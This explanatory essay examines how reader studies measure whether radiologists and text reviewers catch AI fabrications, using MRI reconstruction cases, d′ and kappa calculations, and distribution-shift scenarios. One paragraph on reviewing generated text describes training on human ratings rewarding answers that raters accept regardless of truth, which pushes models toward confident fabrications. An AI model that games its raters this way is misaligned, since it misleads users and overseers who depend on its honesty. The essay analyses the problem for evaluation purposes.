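*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man whose hip was scanned twice in one examination. The conventional scan took 3 minutes 3 seconds and showed a healthy joint. The faster scan took 2 minutes 3 seconds and collected less data, which Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial neural network from Siemens Healthineers, reconstructed into images. Those images showed cartilage coming loose and a diffuse cartilage defect on the head of the femur. The false damage appeared in at least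 11 consecutive images, so a radiologist who checked the neighboring slices would have seen it there too.

Bosbach and colleagues reasonably treat the conventional scan as ground truth, but it could be wrong. Its pixels covered about four times the area of those in the faster scan, and coarse images can hide small defects. Bosbach and colleagues report no surgery that settled which scan was right. The joint was also filled with contrast agent and under 18 kg of traction. Such examinations are unusual and may have been rare in the network's training data.

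### How reader studies work

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the reader sees a faithful image and one with a fabrication, and picks the fabricated one. The share of correct choices, which is 50% for guessing, estimates the reader's AUROC. Readers don't have to decide how suspicious an image must be to flag it. But they know that one of the two images is false, whereas a radiologist at work doesn't know whether an image contains a fabrication.

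A multireader multicase (MRMC) study is closer to clinical practice. Several readers judge the same cases, usually in two versions, such as conventional and AI-reconstructed images. The analysis treats both readers and cases as samples from larger groups, because otherwise a result may reflect one unusually careful radiologist or one easy set of patients.

Adding readers does not make up for a lack of patients. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of conventional and Deep Resolve scans. If each rated both scans in every pair, the study has 904 ratings, all from 26 patients. The pairs cover ten body regions, six of which have four to six pairs each.

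A reader who remembers a patient from the first version may recognize a lesion in the second. Researchers therefore leave a washout period, often several weeks, between the two readings and have half the readers start with each version.

Blinding, which keeps readers from knowing which images came from the network, can fail if those images look different. *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* describes scans of 25 patients' eye sockets in which the network's images had measurably steeper edges. A reader who notices this can guess which images came from the network, and may then rate them according to a general opinion of AI.

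Readers checking for fabrications should first judge the AI image without the reference and commit to an answer, then judge it again next to the reference. Suppose 40 images each contain a planted structure, and readers find 12 of the structures without the reference and 36 with it. The first result, 12 of 40, estimates what a hospital would catch in routine use. The 24 structures found only with the reference are visible enough to find by comparison but convincing enough to be missed without it.

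Readers should also mark where the fabrication is. Otherwise, someone who distrusts a real blood vessel gets credit for detecting a false one elsewhere in the image. Xia and colleagues recommend drawing a box around each suspected hallucination and adding a short description, which takes a physician much less time than outlining the hallucination exactly.

### Skill and willingness to flag

A reader can catch more fabrications simply by flagging more images. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell fabricated images from faithful ones, which it calls sensitivity. (In medicine, "sensitivity" usually means the detection rate.) The standard measure of this ability is

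*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reader who flags 70% of fabrications and 20% of faithful images has a *d*′ of 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37. A reader who guesses has a *d*′ of 0, whatever share of images they flag.

The formula assumes that readers' impressions of faithful and fabricated images follow two bell curves of equal width. If they do, the three readers below are equally skilled, and each would be right about 83% of the time in a two-alternative forced-choice test.

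| Reader | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | Precision if 1% of images are fabricated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious about flagging | 39% | 5% | 1.37 | 7% |
| Moderate | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 3% |
| Quick to flag | 91% | 50% | 1.37 | 2% |

A study that reports only detection rates would rank the third reader far above the first. Detection rates alone can also mislead when comparing images. *Deep learning-based signal amplification of T1-weighted single-dose images improves metastasis detection* (2025) tested a network that strengthens the effect of contrast agent in brain scans. One of the less experienced readers found 58.2% of the metastases on ordinary images and 70.3% on the amplified ones. Readers also reported more false metastases on the amplified images, though the difference was not statistically significant.

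If that reader's false-alarm rate had risen from 10% to 17% (figures invented for illustration), *d*′ would have been 1.49 both times, and the whole gain would have come from flagging more often. The study's results don't show that this happened, but a nonsignificant difference doesn't rule it out. Amplification may well help readers see small metastases, where the gains were largest, while also making other bright spots look like disease.

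### Why image ratings are a poor test

In many reader studies of faster MRI, readers rate how good the images look. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, readers from beginners to experts gave higher scores to images reconstructed by a neural network. The average score for overall quality on T2 scans, a common type, was 4.58 with the network and 3.88 without it. Readers also found that the network's images showed cartilage more clearly, but the false cartilage damage in the hip scan could have scored well on clarity too.

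Readers can miss hallucinations even when the rating scale includes them. Xia and colleagues describe a five-point scale on which 5 means high diagnostic quality with no detectable hallucinations, and 1 means severe hallucinations that make the image unusable. Readers cannot detect a perfectly convincing fabrication without a reference, so they can give the image a 5. The scale also combines image quality with the absence of hallucinations, although an image can have one without the other. A noisy but faithful image has no hallucinations, yet it does not deserve the top score for quality.

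Other studies ask readers to find a particular kind of lesion. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), three blinded readers assessed brain scans from 69 patients for microbleeds, which are tiny deposits left by bleeding. Each scan had been reconstructed with two networks, and a separate type of MRI scan served as the reference, which can show both false and missed microbleeds. But a reader looking for microbleeds has no reason to report an invented blood vessel or a missing fold of the brain.

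For this reason, Kc and colleagues argue that such studies cannot characterize hallucinations in general. The results apply only to the lesion the researchers chose in advance, while a network's fabrications are variable and often unpredictable. If a network fabricated 20 kinds of structure equally often, a perfect test for one kind would cover 5% of its fabrications. In a better test, researchers would plant many different structures and tell readers only that something may be false, though this would still miss kinds of fabrication that nobody thought to plant.

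### Artifacts in clinical scans

The clinical study by Hakim and colleagues, which tested Deep Resolve Boost on brain scans, shows that images can rate well overall and still contain many errors. As quoted in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of the accelerated sequences were at least as good as the standard ones. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts, and existing artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. Anatomy was also harder to make out in several important regions, including the hippocampus and the brainstem.

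If the 95.7% and the 84.8% refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5% of the sequences (95.7 + 84.8 − 100) had both unchanged or better quality and a new artifact. A hospital that looked only at the quality ratings would have little idea how common the artifacts were.

The 84.8% is not a fabrication rate, because some artifacts come from how the scanner collects data rather than from the network. Siemens Healthineers warns users that removing noise can make ordinary artifacts more visible. Faster scanning also moves some of them. Pulsation can leave marks in unexpected places, and tissue from outside the field of view can appear folded into the image. Readers may still mistake these artifacts for disease.

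The two patients with false marks in the temporal lobes show that some artifacts could pass for disease, but the quoted results do not show how often this happens. Estimating the frequency would require readers to sort the new artifacts into harmless ones and ones that could change a diagnosis, preferably before seeing the standard scan.

Research networks had shown similar errors years earlier. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, teams reconstructed brain scans from incomplete data, and the organizers had the complete scans for comparison. According to Kc and colleagues, the challenge's summary report described false brain structures in some entries. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* adds that hallucinations occurred even among the highest-ranked ones. Those networks are old, but a high quality rating for a newer product likewise doesn't rule out hallucinations.

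### How far readers agree

Many tests of automatic detectors rely on human labels, so disagreement between readers limits what those tests can show. Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement when fabrications are rare. Suppose two experts each flag 5 of 100 image patches and have 2 of these in common. They agree on the 2 flagged patches and on 92 unflagged ones, or 94% of the total. If they had flagged 5% of patches at random, they would have agreed on 90.5% anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

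*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.37

The experts agree on nearly every patch, but they both flagged only a quarter of the patches that either of them flagged. This is a little better than the 0.30 measured for the two experts in *HalluGen*.

Correcting for chance agreement also matters for text. The students in *HalluHard* agreed 92.5% of the time on whether a claim was supported. Kappa would be 0.82 if each student had judged 70% of the claims supported, but 0.21 if each had judged 95% supported. Studies that report agreement should therefore also report how often each reader flagged something.

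An average can also hide an important disagreement between readers. In the study of eye sockets, the two neuroradiologists differed on how well the images showed the inner structure of tissue, and the more experienced one preferred the conventional images. One reader's preference is weak evidence, and neither reader was looking for fabrications. Still, sharp edges might impress a less experienced reader, while an expert notices that the detail inside them has changed.

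Readers can agree and still be wrong. Two radiologists who saw only the accelerated hip scan might both have diagnosed cartilage damage, and their kappa would not have shown the error. Readers need to see the reference before their labels can serve as ground truth, and even then they may disagree about whether a small difference is a fabrication or noise.

### Reviewing generated text

Reviewers of AI-written text can look up facts as they work, unlike reviewers of a scan that has no reference. To test them, researchers can mix drafts containing planted errors with sound drafts and give reviewers their usual amount of time. Without the sound drafts, a reviewer who rewrote everything would get a perfect score. The results should include the share of planted errors that reviewers correct and the share of correct statements that they wrongly change.

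Lack of time especially limits what readers can check. The students in *HalluHard* took roughly five minutes per claim, and at that pace a letter with 20 claims would take an hour and 40 minutes. A doctor who has two minutes for a draft reply to a patient has to judge most of its statements by whether they sound plausible.

Readers can't reliably catch fabrications by judging whether a claim is plausible. An expert will probably notice a dose a hundred times too high, but a dose that would be normal for a different patient looks correct until someone checks the medical record. A good test should therefore include both obvious and plausible errors and report the results for each separately, because testing only obvious errors would make reviewers appear better than they are.

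The seriousness of the errors also matters. Xia and colleagues describe Med-HallMark, a collection of model-generated text about medical images that experts annotated for hallucinations. Its six levels are scored from 0 for a catastrophic hallucination to 1 for a correct statement, with minor errors at 0.8. A report of ten statements would average 0.9 with either one catastrophic error or five minor ones, if the rest were correct. A reviewer who misses the catastrophic error does far more harm than one who misses the five minor ones, so the worst error in each report needs a separate score.

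Reviewers' mistakes can also affect later models. When developers train a model on human ratings, they reward the answers that raters accept, whether or not those answers are true. This training cannot discourage fabrications that raters miss, and it may make them more common if raters prefer a complete, assertive answer to an honest "I don't know".

### Readers under distribution shift

None of the reader studies above tests the same people on outputs from both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the evidence on how a shift affects readers is indirect. Still, there are several reasons to expect readers to catch fewer fabrications under a shift.

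A radiologist's experience can have the same gaps as a network's training data. Bosbach and colleagues ask how well a tool trained on adult scans would work for children, or for a disease not yet in the textbooks. A radiologist who mostly reads adult scans may also be unsure what is normal in a child. Some faithful images would then look suspicious and some fabrications would look normal, which would lower *d*′.

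Radiologists learn where common artifacts tend to appear and disregard them there, but new scanning methods can also make this habit less reliable. Siemens Healthineers warns that faster scanning can move pulsation artifacts to a new place. A reader may then mistake one for a lesion, even though the patient's anatomy is familiar.

Rare fabrications may also make readers less willing to flag images. At a fabrication rate of 1%, about 97% of the moderate reader's flags in the table are false alarms. After enough false alarms, that reader may become more cautious and move toward the first row, where the detection rate is 39% instead of 70%, even though *d*′ is the same. If a shift then raises the fabrication rate to 10%, the cautious reader misses 61 of the 100 fabrications in 1,000 images, while the moderate reader would have missed 30.

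A reader's trust can grow without good evidence, because a fabrication that nobody notices looks like a correct output. Suppose one output in 20 is fabricated and a reader catches 39% of the fabrications. The chance of noticing none in 50 outputs is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.39)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37

More than a third of such readers would therefore see no problem in their first 50 cases. Many of them might start to check less carefully, particularly under time pressure. Even if all 50 outputs were correct, they would be little evidence of reliability with a new scanner, a different group of patients or an updated model.

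Researchers could test readers directly with the smooth and sharp CT images from the study by Kc and colleagues. Both kinds come from the same raw scans, so researchers could plant the same false structures in each and measure readers' *d*′ on both. Readers would need a washout period between the two sets, because the anatomy is identical. The test would show whether the unfamiliar image style makes fabrications harder to see, but not whether unfamiliar anatomy does.

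A small test could easily miss the effect. With 100 fabricated and 100 faithful images, all independent, a reader with a *d*′ of 1.37 has a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 1.7. If two image styles were each tested with that many images, a single reader's *d*′ would have to differ between them by about 0.5 to stand out from chance. Using several readers would reduce the uncertainty, as long as the cases also came from enough patients.

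### Ways to help readers

Reviewers usually benefit most from having something to compare the output with. For text, a system can show the relevant source passage next to each claim, which saves the reviewer most of the search. This works only if the passage is the right one and the reviewer reads it. A citation link alone helps less, because a busy reviewer may assume that someone has already checked the claim.

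For scans, the equivalent is to scan the patient again. In the hip examination, the fast and conventional scans together took 5 minutes 6 seconds, 67% longer than the conventional scan alone, so using both for every patient would cancel the time saved. Adding the conventional scan only when the fast image shows something suspicious would take less time. If one patient in ten needed it, the average would be about 2 minutes 21 seconds, 23% less than scanning everyone conventionally.

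Repeating only suspicious scans doesn't protect patients when the network has removed a real lesion, because the fast image looks normal and nobody orders another. It does protect them against false lesions, but the radiologist has to read the image while the patient is still in the scanner, or the patient must come back. When a missed lesion would be especially harmful, it may be safer to keep at least one conventional sequence for every patient.

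A detector can highlight suspect words or parts of an image to show readers where to look first. sFRC can do this for images during testing. But readers may then pay less attention to whatever the detector leaves unmarked. For example, a reader who catches half of all fabrications unaided might, with highlights, catch 90% of the marked ones but only 20% of the unmarked ones.

| | Fabrications the detector marks | Fabrications the reader catches |
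|---|---:|---:|
| No highlights | – | 50% |
| Highlights, familiar inputs | 80% | 76% |
| Highlights, after a shift | 30% | 41% |

In this example, highlighting helps the reader a lot on familiar inputs, but after the shift the reader does worse with it than without it. The reader may not notice the change, because the remaining highlights can look as convincing as before. An evaluation should therefore measure the reader and the detector together, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

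Bosbach and colleagues suggest that a person, or a second or third independent AI tool, review reconstructed images. Fatigue does not affect an AI tool, but one trained on similar scans may fail to flag the same false structure. A second radiologist may also miss it if both radiologists see only the reconstructed image.

Hospitals can also limit how much missing signal the network has to make up for. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, warn that very high acceleration can create false lesions or make real ones disappear, and urge radiologists and health systems to evaluate these tools critically themselves. The hip case suggests that scan time alone is a poor guide to the risk. The faster scan saved only a third of the time, but its pixels covered about a quarter of the area of those in the slower scan, and the scanner recorded the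 signal once instead of averaging two recordings. The network therefore had much less signal per pixel than the time saving implies.
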